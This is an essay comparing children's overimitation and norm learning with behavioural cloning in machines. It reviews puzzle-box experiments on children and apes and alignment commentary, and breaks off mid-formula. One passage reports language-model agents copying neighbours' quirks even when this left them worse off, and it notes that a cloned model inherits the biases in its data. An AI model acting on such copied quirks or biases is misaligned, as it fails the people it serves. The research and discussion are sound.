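# Children's overimitation and norm learning as an analogy for machine imitation learning

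## Overimitation, behavioural cloning and the argument that links them

A four-year-old watches an adult tap the top of a transparent box with a stick, open a small door in the front and take out a sticker. The child can see that the stick touches nothing connected to the door. When their turn comes, children could get the sticker faster by just opening the door, but they tend to tap the box first. Psychologists call this overimitation, which means copying steps of a demonstration that the observer can see are not needed for its goal. A visibly unnecessary step, like the tap, is called an irrelevant action.

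The word "visibly" matters in that definition. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues' review *Over-imitation*, which covers 54 studies published between 2005 and 2018, counts a case only if the learner can perceive that the step is useless. A child who copies taps on an opaque box may suppose that the taps release a hidden catch, and the review classes that as learning how an object works. It also stresses that whether a step is unnecessary depends on which goal one assumes. The tap is unnecessary if the child wants only the sticker, but it is part of the goal if the child wants to do the task the way the demonstrator did. The label "overimitation", which Derek Lyons and two colleagues at Yale coined in 2007, is a little misleading, because these children copy exactly what they saw and add nothing.

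A child who skips the demonstrated tap and goes straight to the door is emulating, which means reaching the demonstrator's goal without copying the method. Chimpanzees did this with a clear box in Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten's 2005 experiment, which started the field.

So far this is only copying. Suppose a second child opens the door without tapping it, and the first protests that you have to tap it first. For the first child, the tap has become a norm, a standard for behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and may correct one another for breaking. The protest is a sanction, any response that marks a behaviour as a violation, from a complaint to exclusion from the group. A norm that requires an action ("tap before you open") is a prescription, and a norm that forbids one ("do not shake the box") is a prohibition. If the two children are racing for a single sticker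 and the first one still taps, the tap works as a side constraint, a limit on how a goal may be pursued that a person keeps even when breaking it would serve the goal better.

Prescriptions and prohibitions both remove options. "Tap before you open" forbids opening an untapped box, which rules out one way of reaching the sticker. But a child can see an adult tap the box, whereas an adult who refrains from shaking it gives the child nothing in particular to see. This difference matters for machines that learn by imitation, because most of what people would like them to learn is restraint.

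### How machines copy people

Behavioural cloning trains a model to copy a demonstrator, which is the person or system whose behaviour is recorded. It uses supervised learning, meaning that the model trains on examples labelled with the right answer. Here each example is a situation, and its label is the action the demonstrator took. Engineers adjust the model until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The demonstrator need not be human. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the "expert" as one or more proficient agents, and a model cloned from another program would get human habits only through that program, if at all.

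In an early case, around 1990, Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a car using images of the road paired with a human driver's steering. Brian Christian describes this in 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an interview about his book *The Alignment Problem* (2020), which has a chapter called "Imitation". Using images of roughly 30 by 30 pixels, the network steered along the highway between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie for two hours without Pomerleau having to intervene. It did not brake, accelerate or change lanes. Nobody had told the network why drivers stay in lane. Ordinary driving also gave it no examples of a car that had already drifted at an odd angle, so one small mistake could lead a network trained this way into situations its training examples did not cover.

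Language models are the largest case of behavioural cloning. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the token the writer put next. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer does the same with a chosen set of instructions and good responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats both stages as behavioural cloning, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes instruction fine-tuning as supervised learning at its core.

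Developers usually follow imitation learning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes and does not show it what to do. These rewards may not depend on what the model learned by imitation, so some of it may be lost.

### The argument in five steps

One old worry about capable machines is that they will take the shortest route to whatever goal they have, and that the shortest route may run over people. A learner that picked up "how we do it" along with "what we are after" might be less inclined to do so. Put as an argument, the hope looks like this:

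1. Children copy the means as well as the end.
2. They treat the copied means as binding.
3. Means that bind are constraints.
4. Machine imitation also copies means.
5. So machine imitation can pass on human constraints.

Each line needs its own kind of evidence, and success with one does not carry over to the next.

**Children copy the means.** This claim can be tested with behavioural experiments and is the best supported of the five. The experimenter has to make it visible that the demonstrated steps are useless, and should include a comparison group of children who saw no demonstration, since children also tap boxes for fun. Hoehl and colleagues list several ways in which the laboratory setting could increase copying. Children may want to prove that they paid attention, assume that a new toy comes with rules, or take an adult's exaggeratedly pointless gesture as a hint about what the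 adult expects of them. But they also point to work in which both children and adults copied useless steps without knowing that they were in a study.

Copying alone cannot show that a child treats the copied means as binding. She might tap because she thinks the tap does something, because she wants the adult to like her, or because she takes tapping to be how one opens this box, and only in the last case has she learned a rule. In the Yale study that gave overimitation its name, neither warnings nor time pressure stopped the children (Medical Xpress, 2007), which could suggest that they were following a rule. Lyons instead argued that they had already built the useless actions into their idea of how the object works, and so were making a causal mistake. Distinguishing these explanations requires other observations, such as what children do when someone else leaves the step out, or whether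 they copy less when they have an ordinary explanation for the adult's behaviour. In *The Rationality of (Over)imitation*, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the puzzle that even infants imitate selectively and efficiently, yet children and adults overimitate.

**Binding means are constraints.** This sounds true by definition, and partly it is. The trouble is in the clause "even when breaking it would serve the goal better". People keep plenty of rules only while keeping them is cheap. So the claim needs an experiment that puts a price on compliance, and the early signs are awkward for it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, cite research in which preschoolers copied fewer useless steps once copying cost them something. That is sensible of the preschoolers, but a limit that gives way to a modest cost is not a side constraint in the full sense. (There is a way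 out. Perhaps the cost led the children to conclude that the step had never been a rule, in which case the experiment leaves open how firmly they hold the rules they do recognise.)

Machine imitation copies means, the particular actions a demonstrator uses to reach a goal. The evidence for this is mostly technical, and the claim nearly follows from the training procedure. A cloned policy learns to give the recorded action a high probability whether or not that action served the goal, and the training data need not mention a goal. If the demonstrators make an unnecessary tap, the policy learns to make it too. But "copying means" may cover more for machines than it does for children. If children copy because they infer rules, they pick out the steps that seem deliberate or required, whereas a cloned policy picks up whatever is regular in its data, including the demonstrators' tics and errors.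 To find out whether a model can tell a rule from a habit, a researcher has to present it with both at once.

Experiments on children cannot establish the argument's conclusion, that machine imitation can pass on human constraints. Testing it requires trained models in situations where breaking a constraint brings an advantage, preferably after reinforcement learning. Christian's interview with 80,000 Hours gives some reason for caution even before such tests. He observes that supervised learning by default reproduces whatever process made the training data, so a résumé-screening tool trained on a company's hiring in the 1990s will hire the way the company did then. A cloned model would likewise inherit people's lapses along with their scruples, in whatever proportion they appear in the data.

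His other example is about incentives. The Go program AlphaGo chose which moves to consider using a network trained on roughly 50 million positions to predict what strong human players had done. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on the results of its own search instead of human games, and it found moves that human players had not thought of. In Go this was only an improvement, because nothing in the human style of play protected anybody. A developer in another field who expected the same gain would have the same reason to drop imitation, along with any restraint that came with it.

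### Who has drawn the comparison, and for what purpose

Most writers who compare children with machines stop well before the fifth step of the argument, and some use the comparison to argue for the opposite conclusion.

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to endorsing the conclusion. Its introduction lists several practical benefits, one of which is that robots able to learn human values and moral norms could carry out tasks within "the constraints defined by those values". This remark is about robots that have already learned the norms, and it does not claim that copying alone would teach them. The paper provides small simulated worlds in which artificial agents can practise skills that the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Jerome Bruner studied in infants, such as following a pointing finger or swapping roles in a shared task.

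Christian discusses cars trained by behavioural cloning together with overimitating children, and he calls imitation a big part of the "human alignment strategy". When his interviewer raises overimitation as another way for imitation to fail, Christian replies that it involves theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and intend. He says the child reasons that the adult knows the step looks pointless, and knows that the child can see this, so the adult must have some deeper reason for showing it. If the adult has an obvious excuse, such as an injury, the child drops the step.

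This supports the argument about the child but weakens it for the machine, because Pomerleau's network learned to steer without considering why the driver turned the wheel. Even for the child, "some deeper reason" is not yet a rule, since the child might equally suspect that the step has a use nobody has explained. Christian's discussion then turns to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers the goal behind the behaviour it observes and finds its own way to reach it. A Stanford helicopter that learned stunts this way could perform them better than the human pilot it had watched. In the vocabulary of the child studies, this is emulation, and it discards what the five-step argument is meant to preserve.

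*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, a 2026 reinforcement learning simulation study, compares learners that lean towards an expert's choices with learners that let those choices change how much they value the options. It connects this contrast to human overimitation and chimpanzee emulation. Copying choices was robust for learners that had an internal model of their environment but fragile for those without one, which might explain why overimitation suits humans better than chimpanzees. The simulated agents had no norms to break, so the result concerns when copying is useful and leaves open whether copied behaviour would be binding.

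In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik calls children the alignment problem that humans have always had. Her column does not mention imitation, though it is easy to cite in support of the argument. Her answer is caregiving, in which parents, grandparents and teachers hand down values and also give children a protected space to revise or even reject them. On this view, passing on a limit that the next generation could never question would be a failure of upbringing.

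When Gopnik writes about imitation, she uses it to distinguish children from machines. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe large language models as imitation engines and liken behavioural cloning to a novice who copies the use of a tool without understanding it. They argue that human imitation is different from early on, because children work out what the demonstrator is trying to do and discard failed attempts and mistakes. They treat overimitation as evidence in an unsettled debate about how far children simply transmit what they see. In their experiment, 42 children aged three to seven chose a substitute for a missing tool, such as a plant pot to hold a hot cup of coffee when there was no sleeve. Children picked the object that would do the job about 85% of the time and adults about 96%, while the language models tended to pick a coffee lid, which is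 merely associated with coffee. Those models date from early 2023 and are no guide to current systems, and the task tested invention, not rule-following. The more durable methodological point is that two learners can behave alike for quite different reasons, which only controlled variations of the task can distinguish.

Other work draws lessons from human development without relying on imitation. In 2022 some alignment researchers argued that people are the one working example of general intelligence that comes to care about others, so the field should study how learning within a single lifetime produces that care. They suggested that it comes from crude reward circuits shaped by experience. Critics replied that people may treat each other well because they are roughly equal in power, which would not be true of a very capable machine. Defenders pointed to parents and to people who care about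 animals as examples of care despite unequal power. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* makes a similar case for studying why we trust some people. One commenter on it objected that the gap between early-learned behaviour and the hard part of human alignment is "pretty massive". That objection applies with some force to overimitation, such as a four-year-old's persistence in tapping a box.

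The most direct comparison comes from the group around Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University. Wynn and colleagues study normative competence, the ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions which rules a group enforces, and to follow them. They are particularly interested in silly rules, arbitrary norms that a group enforces even though they have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as dress codes and greeting rituals. The tap on the box would be a good example. Silly rules make a clean test because a learner cannot deduce them from their benefits and must learn them from the people who follow them. Drawing on the developmental literature, Hadfield's group holds that children copy useless acts because they infer that a norm lies behind them, and that they copy less when another explanation is available. In the group's 2026 experiments, language-model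 agents copied both an enforced rule and their neighbours' personal quirks, and continued to do so when the quirks left them worse off.

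## Who copies useless actions, and when they stop

The claim that children copy an adult's method goes back to *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)* (Horner and Whiten, 2005). Horner and Whiten gave young chimpanzees and nursery children an opaque puzzle box and a clear one that worked in the same way. Each box had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a small door. A reward lay at the bottom of a tube that started at the front hole. A rod pushed into the top hole only hit a barrier. An adult knocked on the bolt with a metal rod, removed the bolt and poked the rod into the top hole. Then she opened the door and used the rod to pull the reward out through the front.

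With the opaque box, observers could not tell that the first half of this was useless, so it was reasonable to copy all of it. With the clear box, they could see the rod stop at the barrier. The tube was black in both boxes, so learners could not aim for a visible reward. Horner and Whiten predicted that learners who used what they could see of the barrier would copy everything on the opaque box and skip the actions on the top of the clear one.

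The twelve chimpanzees were wild-born, two to six years old, and lived at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each watched three demonstrations before its first try and one more before each of two further tries, and then went through the same routine with the other box. Sixteen children aged three and four, from nurseries in St Andrews and Dundee, did the same for a sticker instead of food. Half of each species began with the opaque box. The researchers counted the rod insertions that went into the useless top hole, as a share of all insertions, and took the median for each group:

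| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees that began with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

These percentages are shares of pokes, so the 59% does not mean that 59% of the chimpanzees copied. In later studies with this kind of box, the adult poked the top hole three times and the front hole once, so an exact copy scores 75%. The children's medians are all close to that.

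The chimpanzees that began with the clear box still ignored the top hole when they got the opaque one, apparently because they remembered what was inside. Children who began with the clear box had the same information but kept poking into the top hole.

Another part of the experiment suggests that chimpanzees are not just poor copyists. The adult opened the front door either by lifting it or by sliding it, and both ways worked. Chimpanzees that had seen her lift it lifted it 96% of the time (again a median), compared with 33% for those that had seen her slide it. The chimpanzees also seem to have understood why the rod was useless in the top hole. In follow-up tests they had to choose between two rakes, only one of which could reach some food. They chose correctly 80% of the time when the test was whether the rake touched the food, and 75% when a clear barrier blocked one of the rakes.

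Horner and Whiten suspected that the children might be copying to please the experimenter. In a pilot, children told her they thought the game was about copying, and they were eager to show her how well they could do it. So in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while an inconspicuous camera recorded. The children still copied, and they typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which hid what they had done. This makes showing off an unlikely explanation, though a child who had decided the game was about copying could keep playing it alone.

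The samples were small. No group got the box without first seeing a demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show how often a child would poke the top hole unprompted. A human demonstrated for both species, which may have given the chimpanzees less reason to care how she did it. Some primatologists have objected that poking sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees, so the animals with the opaque box may have learned only where to poke. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that chimpanzees imitate when they cannot see the mechanism. It would still show that the chimpanzees dropped a useless step when they could see it was useless, and that the children did not.

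### Other apes

Clay and Tennie, in *Is Overimitation a Uniquely Human Phenomenon?*, used gestures to avoid the problem of sticks and holes. An experimenter made meaningless hand movements over a box before the learner had a turn. The box was not built to open, partly because frustrated learners might fall back on copying, according to Science News' *When kids imitate others, they’re just being human*. The 77 children, aged 3 to 5, readily copied the gestures. None of the 46 bonobos, aged 3 to 29, copied them. One that the researchers filmed skipped the gestures and tried to pry the box open.

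A 2011 study that Hoehl and colleagues include in their review found no overimitation in captive orangutans either. In 2021, *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reported that there was still no evidence of it in non-human primates. That claim rests on only a handful of ape studies, compared with dozens on children, and the apes in the two experiments above were learning from a member of another species. Still, a result of zero out of 46 is hard to attribute to a small sample.

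### From toddlers to adults

With unfamiliar objects, children copy more useless steps as they get older, even though they also get better at understanding mechanisms. Hoehl and colleagues review results from the clear box, which researchers have given to a wider range of ages than any other task of this kind. Toddlers of 23 months copied almost none of the useless actions. Copying then rose sharply, by about 45%, between late infancy and the preschool years. It rose slowly between three and six, and adults copied nearly everything. The 2025 paper *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* summarizes the field similarly, with overimitation first appearing between 18 months and three years.

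The sharp rise may depend on whom children are willing to learn from. Nicola McGuigan and colleagues tested three- and five-year-olds in *Imitation of causally opaque versus causally transparent tool use* (2007). The five-year-olds copied an adult on video as much as one in the room. The three-year-olds copied the adult in the room, but after a video they performed no more useless actions than a control group. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) gave 94 children aged five to eight a task with familiar objects that required very little causal reasoning. Copying increased with age, and the older children copied more when the demonstrator was live and, surprisingly, when she did not make eye contact.

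Older children usually copy more useless actions, but familiar routines can reverse this trend. When an adult added useless steps to a routine like making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied fewer of them than three-year-olds. The study's proposed explanation is that the younger children struggled to organise the steps around the goal. If so, they copied because they had trouble planning, and their copying is weak evidence of whether they thought the steps were required.

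McGuigan and two colleagues point out in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) that children have good developmental reasons to copy faithfully, but that it is less clear why adults should. One obvious reason for adults in a laboratory is that somebody has just shown them a strange procedure, and they assume the experimenter wants them to repeat it.

Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, removed that reason by not telling people they were in an experiment. They put a clear puzzle box among the games in a visitor area at Edinburgh Zoo. When someone started playing with the neighbouring exhibit, a researcher posing as another visitor went to the box, removed a bolt, struck a rod against the box's false ceiling and then took a laminated note out through the front. She laughed at the note, put everything back and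 walked off. She gave no instruction and had left before the visitor took a turn.

Of the 100 visitors who saw this, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence. Of the 121 who came to the box without seeing a demonstration, 18 did. The researchers found no difference between children aged four to nine, children aged ten to fifteen, and adults. Of the 84 who copied, 78 also removed the bolt the way the demonstrator had, by pushing or dragging it. Afterwards, nobody said they had realised it was an experiment.

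The exact gap is uncertain for three reasons. Whiten and colleagues counted only visitors who got the note out. This left out anyone in the comparison group who poked at the top hole for a minute and then gave up, so the 18 may be an underestimate. The comparison group also included people who reached the box before the researcher could start her demonstration, and they may have been more inclined to work things out for themselves. The two researchers who staged the scene also did the scoring. But these problems probably don't account for a difference of 84% against 15%. The result makes it unlikely that overimitation is just something people do for experimenters.

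### Differences between cultures and between children

Most of the participants so far grew up in Western countries. In *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman Children and the Origins of Human Cultural Cognition*, Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010) compared children from a large industrialised city with children from remote Bushman communities in southern Africa. The two groups behaved similarly, which the researchers took as a first indication that overimitation might be universal. Researchers have since found it in Aboriginal Australian children and in children in Japan and Vanuatu.

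Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, doubted that these comparisons were broad enough, because each non-Western group had a history of close contact with Western cultures. They tested two peoples of the Congo Basin, the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, and the Ngandu. Among participants who got the reward, 60% of Aka children emulated, taking the efficient route, compared with 15% of Ngandu children, 11% of Aka adults, and no Western children of a similar age.

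Aka children of four to seven copied about as much as Western toddlers of 23 to 30 months, but Aka adults copied as much as Western adults. The Aka therefore seem to start overimitating later than Westerners do. However, Berl and Hewlett compared different people at each age, so a difference between generations could also explain the pattern. Hewlett and others have since suggested that the timing depends on how egalitarian a society is and how its adults look after children.

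Parents' attitudes to conformity vary too. Parents in Vanuatu are more likely than parents in the United States to regard a child who conforms as intelligent and well behaved. When an adult presented an action as a convention, children in both countries copied it at high rates. When she presented it as a way to get something done, children in Vanuatu still copied it more than American children did. On this evidence, culture affects how much people overimitate, at what age they begin and in which situations, but researchers have not yet found a population that never does it. The first step of the argument, that children copy the means, therefore applies beyond Western preschoolers, though children vary a lot in how much they do so.

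Overimitation also varies within a culture. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017) found that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls did across the cultures it compared. Two studies found that autistic children overimitated as much as other children, and two found that they did so less. Hoehl and colleagues think the samples and procedures may partly explain the disagreement, since autistic children who needed less support generally differed less from other children. A 2014 meta-analysis found that autistic people had difficulty with imitation but not with emulation, which fits the idea that copying for social reasons is partly separate from learning how to get a result.

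### When children leave the useless step out

Children copy more selectively than the box experiments suggest. A learner who copied everything would be a poor model of norm learning, because people's behaviour is full of accidents and personal habits that nobody intends as rules.

In the best-known study, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had 14-month-olds watch an adult operate an apparatus with her head. The infants tended not to copy her if her hands were busy holding something, which explained the odd method, but were more likely to use their own heads if her hands were free. Psychologists call this rational imitation. It is not strictly overimitation, because pressing with the head is clumsy but does work. The result suggests that infants consider why an adult acted as she did, as well as what she did.

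This selectivity may not last. Gellén and Buttelmann gave the same task to children of 14, 18, 24 and 36 months, and only the youngest took account of the adult's constraints. The older children copied her whatever the circumstances and looked at her as they did so, as if checking that she had noticed. So children seem to stop allowing for the demonstrator's situation at about the age when they start to copy useless steps.

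Preschoolers are less likely to copy a useless action if the demonstrator marks it as a mistake by saying "whoops" than if she says "there". Children also copied more after "I will show you how to get the toy out" than after "I will show you one way to get the toy out", presumably because "one way" implies that there are others.

Stefanie Keupp and four colleagues studied this sensitivity to context in 2015. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the experiment showed that children can interpret a demonstration as being about the reward or about the whole sequence of actions, and that they choose between these interpretations according to the situation. A child who skips the tap may therefore remember it but have decided that it does not apply.

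A year later Keupp and another group of colleagues made the useless step destructive, so that the experimenter lost something valuable if the child performed it. Children then copied it less, whether the experimenter had presented the sequence as an activity with its own name or as a way of achieving a result. When nothing was at stake, children had copied the step more if the sequence was presented as a named activity.

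The loss fell on the experimenter, so the children also had a moral reason to drop the pointless step. They may have weighed "this is how we do it" against "do not cause harm" and chosen the second, as one would hope. This complicates the common reading that children give up a pointless step once it leads to a loss. If a child gave up the step for a bigger prize of her own, that would be much better evidence about whether copied rules hold as side constraints.

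Experiments in which copying puts the child at a disadvantage are harder to interpret than they first appear. In a 2011 study by Lyons and colleagues, children kept up the useless steps in a race against an orangutan puppet, although this made them lose repeatedly. They may have accepted the losses to keep a rule, or they may have thought that the puppet was supposed to do the steps too and were playing fair as they understood the game. In a later experiment, children gave up a larger reward by copying a model, but they did no worse than children left to find a solution by trial and error. A child who would not have found the better option anyway loses little by copying. Copying is a real sacrifice only if the child knows that a better way exists and is able to use it.

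When children do know a better way, what they do depends on how they learned it. Five-year-olds who first saw the efficient method performed no useless actions. After a second adult demonstrated the useless steps, some children copied them, but the rate rose only to that of children who had seen no demonstration. In a 2014 experiment by Hoehl and colleagues, five-year-olds instead learned the useless steps first, from a friendly adult who spoke to them directly, and then saw a second adult demonstrate the quick way. The children switched if she was friendly too, but if she ignored them, they kept doing the useless steps, even though they were alone in the room and knew that they could get the reward however they liked.

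The presence of the demonstrator matters too. In a 2011 study by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank, four-year-olds watched two adults open a box, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the box to the child. Children performed the useless steps when the adult who had performed them stayed, and skipped them when the efficient adult stayed. This looks more like politeness than a belief that the steps were needed to open the box.

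Two other studies disagree about whether children keep copying useless actions once they think the experiment is over. Lyons and colleagues found that they did. McGuigan and Robertson (2015) found that children of a similar age, most of whom had copied until then, switched to the efficient method once they heard that the experiment had ended. Copying can also fade with time. In one study of two populations, people of every age performed fewer useless actions at a second session, but still copied the useful ones and reached the goal.

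Children are not always selective about whom they copy. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied antisocial models as readily as prosocial ones, and preferred the prosocial ones only after they became aware that the task had more than one solution.

### What the scores measure

Several of these disagreements may come from the way researchers measure copying. Hoehl and colleagues devote a long supplement to the problem, and scoring is where it is easiest to see. Suppose an adult removes two bolts, taps three times inside the top hole and then pokes the rod once into the front to get the reward. A child removes both bolts, taps once and gets the reward with one poke. Here is how she does under five scoring rules that researchers have used:

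| What the researchers count | This child | An exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all rod insertions that go into the top hole | 50% | 75% |
| Number of insertions into the top hole | 1 | 3 |
| Matching useless actions (two bolts and three taps) | 3 | 5 |
| Bolt removal and tapping, each either done or not done | 2 | 2 |
| Bolt removal only, done or not done | yes | yes |

She scores as a perfect copyist under the last two rules but reproduces only a third of the adult's taps under the second. A psychologist can reasonably use a yes-or-no score to find out whether children copy at all, but a claim that older children copy more *faithfully* needs a finer score.

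The share of insertions, which Horner and Whiten used, also falls whenever a learner needs several attempts at the front hole, even if the learner copied every useless step. Three of their twelve chimpanzees mashed the food into the bottom of the tube and could not lever it out, and each additional poke would have lowered their scores. This could slightly exaggerate the gap between the species, but it cannot easily explain why the same animals behaved so differently with the two boxes.

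Comparison groups are another weak point, because children play with levers and buttons even without a demonstration. A later team compared two kinds of demonstration, and one led to significantly more useless actions than the other. But even the higher rate was no different from that of children who had seen no demonstration. Without this third group, the study would have appeared to show overimitation, but the researchers concluded that neither demonstration had reliably produced it.

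Copying a useless step also counts as overimitation only if the child sees that the step is useless, and children may not. A clear box helps, but a child who has grown up with remote controls and touchscreens has good reason to think that touching one thing can affect another at a distance. The choice of tool can also mislead children. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* notes that studies with high rates of copying have often used the same tool for the useless and the useful actions. A child who watches a rod pull out a sticker may well suppose that the rod's earlier action did something too.

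The setting also affects how much children copy. Children passed useless steps along a chain of learners more faithfully when an adult had introduced the steps playfully rather than seriously. Some researchers stay in the room while the child has a turn, some turn their backs and pretend to be busy, and some leave. They demonstrate once, twice or three times. Many reports do not mention where the parents were. Since children's copying depends on who is watching, two laboratories can get different results from experiments that sound the same.

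This is a serious problem for quoting a single rate of overimitation for "children". Hoehl and colleagues suggest that a meta-analysis would help, and recommend that researchers report several scores side by side, as Berl and Hewlett did with four. The rise from toddlers to adults is less affected than most findings, because much of it comes from people of different ages working on the same box. The difference between children and apes is probably too large for any scoring rule to remove. Claims about what causes small differences in how much children copy are less secure, particularly when they depend on comparing percentages from separate studies.

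## Why children copy: causal error, belonging or rules

Psychologists have defended three explanations for a child's tapping. She may mistakenly think it helps cause the result, want to belong, or believe that tapping is the rule. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is correct from scoring her tapping, however detailed the score.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, look past the imitation to how the child reacts afterwards, where the explanations come apart:

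| Why the child taps | She sees the door open without a tap | Someone else gets the sticker without tapping | The adult who tapped has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the tap helps to open the door | She stops | She has no complaint | She taps |
| She wants to belong | She may go on tapping | She has no complaint | She taps less |
| She thinks tapping is the rule | She goes on tapping | She protests | She taps |

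The timing of a protest matters too. A child who thought the tap was necessary might well give a warning while the door was still shut, but she would have no reason to object once it had opened without the tap.

### Causal error

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, proposed that children automatically treat whatever an adult does on purpose to an unfamiliar object as a clue to how the object works. This is usually a good way to learn, since the workings of most household machines are hidden. But when the adult does something useless, the child ends up with a false belief about the object. If this account is right, children should copy useless actions even when they have no social reason to, because they are trying to do only what is necessary but mistake the useless actions for necessary ones.

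The Yale team began by teaching children not to copy. An experimenter showed 63 children aged three to five how to get a toy dinosaur out of each of eight familiar, see-through containers. With all but one container, he added a pointless step, such as tapping a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each container, he asked the child which actions he "had to do" and which were just silly. He praised right answers and corrected most of the wrong ones, for instance by getting the dinosaur out without using the feather.

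Straight afterwards he fetched an unfamiliar, largely transparent object with a toy turtle inside. He got the turtle out with a mixture of useful and useless actions, reset the object and left the room, telling the child to get the turtle "however you want". The children copied the useless actions anyway. Another 62 children went through the same training but never saw anyone open the objects, and few of them touched the useless mechanisms, so the objects were not too hard for children this age to work out.

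*The hidden structure of overimitation* reports the size of the difference as odds ratios. The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. The demonstration clearly mattered for all three objects, but by very different amounts. The odds of working the useless mechanism were 147 times higher on the Puzzle Box for children who had watched the adult than for those who had not, 22 times higher on the Cage and 5 times higher on the Dome. These are not ratios of rates, so if one in five children had worked the Dome's useless mechanism unprompted, for example, an odds ratio of 5 would put the rate after a demonstration at a little over half.

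The older children, at least, had learned from the training. Of those aged four and over, 76% got full marks on it, compared with 41% of the younger ones. But children with full marks copied just as much as the rest.

Lyons and colleagues also noticed that children did not copy everything. The adult's useless action on the Cage was to turn a metal basket, which he sometimes did by an awkward handle on the top. Of the children who saw him use that handle and copied the turn, 78% used the side handle or the wire mesh instead, which was easier. Since these children evidently cared about efficiency, Lyons and colleagues infer that they turned the basket because they thought it had to be turned. This is a fair argument against the idea that children copy just for the fun of it, but a weaker one against the idea that they follow a rule, because people who have to do something pointless also look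 for the easiest way to do it.

The experimenter then tested whether children would still copy outside the study. He told them it was over, gave them a prize and, seemingly in a rush before the next child arrived, asked them to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall significantly with the Cage and the Dome. It did fall significantly with the Puzzle Box, but children still worked the useless mechanism four times as often as those who had never seen a demonstration.

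Finally, the experimenter warned a new group of 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", like the feather, and told them firmly to leave it out. Their rate of copying did not differ significantly from that of children who had received no warning. But only 53 children contributed to the Puzzle Box comparison, and a difference as large as the one Lyons and colleagues found there would arise by chance about one time in ten if the warning had no effect. The warning could have had a moderate effect that the comparison was too small to detect.

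The warning is also ambiguous. "Only do the things you have to do" rules out the useless step if the child takes "have to" to mean physically necessary, and the training had tried to establish that meaning (you have to take the lid off, or the dinosaur won't come out). But people also say "have to" about rules. A child who thought that turning the basket was the proper way to do this could have turned it and still obeyed the instruction as she understood it.

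Another experiment tested the causal explanation. Even young infants are surprised when one object seems to move another without touching it, so if children copy a useless step because they think it is a cause, they should stop when it could only work at a distance. The researchers built an object in two halves, the Igloo, and an adult did the useless action on one half and the useful one on the other. When a connector joined the halves, children copied the useless action. When the halves stood apart, they copied it no more than children who had seen no demonstration. The groups were small (29 children between them) and the difference was only just significant, but the result fits the causal explanation.

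Later work makes it hard to explain all overimitation as causal error. Marsh and colleagues gave children familiar objects with no mechanism to misunderstand. For example, an adult took the elastic band off a box, slid the box along the table and back, and then lifted the lid. Although told to get the toy out as quickly as possible, 62% of the children copied at least one pointless action. The children then rated the actions on a scale from a smartly dressed man (sensible) to a clown (silly). Those who had copied an action rated it as sillier than those who had not. If they had copied it because they falsely believed it was useful, they should have rated it as less silly.

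In 2011 Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked five-year-olds before their turn whether they were going to perform the useless step, and why. According to Marsh and colleagues, only 10% gave a causal reason and the other 90% could not justify the step. This is some evidence against Lyons's causal explanation, but the children who couldn't give a reason didn't cite a rule either. The analysis also included only children who went on to copy, so it doesn't show how the others thought.

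### Copying as a reasonable inference

Lyons treats overimitation as a side effect of a useful habit. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) suggests that a child could copy useless steps without making a reasoning error. A child who once sees an adult wipe her hands before opening a jar has some reason to think that the wiping matters. After seeing the adult open several jars and wipe her hands before only some of them, the child can work out that it does not.

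They express this with Bayes' rule. A learner's confidence in a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* is proportional to how well the hypothesis fits the data, multiplied by her confidence in it beforehand:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

The data are the actions the adult performed and whether the effect followed. A hypothesis is a list of the action sequences that work. The list can include any sequence the adult performed and any shorter ending of it, so if the adult taps and then opens, "open" on its own is also a candidate. In the model, a sequence on the list always produces the effect, so P(d | h) is 1 if the hypothesis fits everything the child has seen and 0 if it does not.

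P(h), the confidence beforehand, combines two assumptions about the world. One is that only a few sequences work. The other is that adults do not usually waste effort, which makes longer sequences better candidates. A candidate with *n* actions goes on the list with probability

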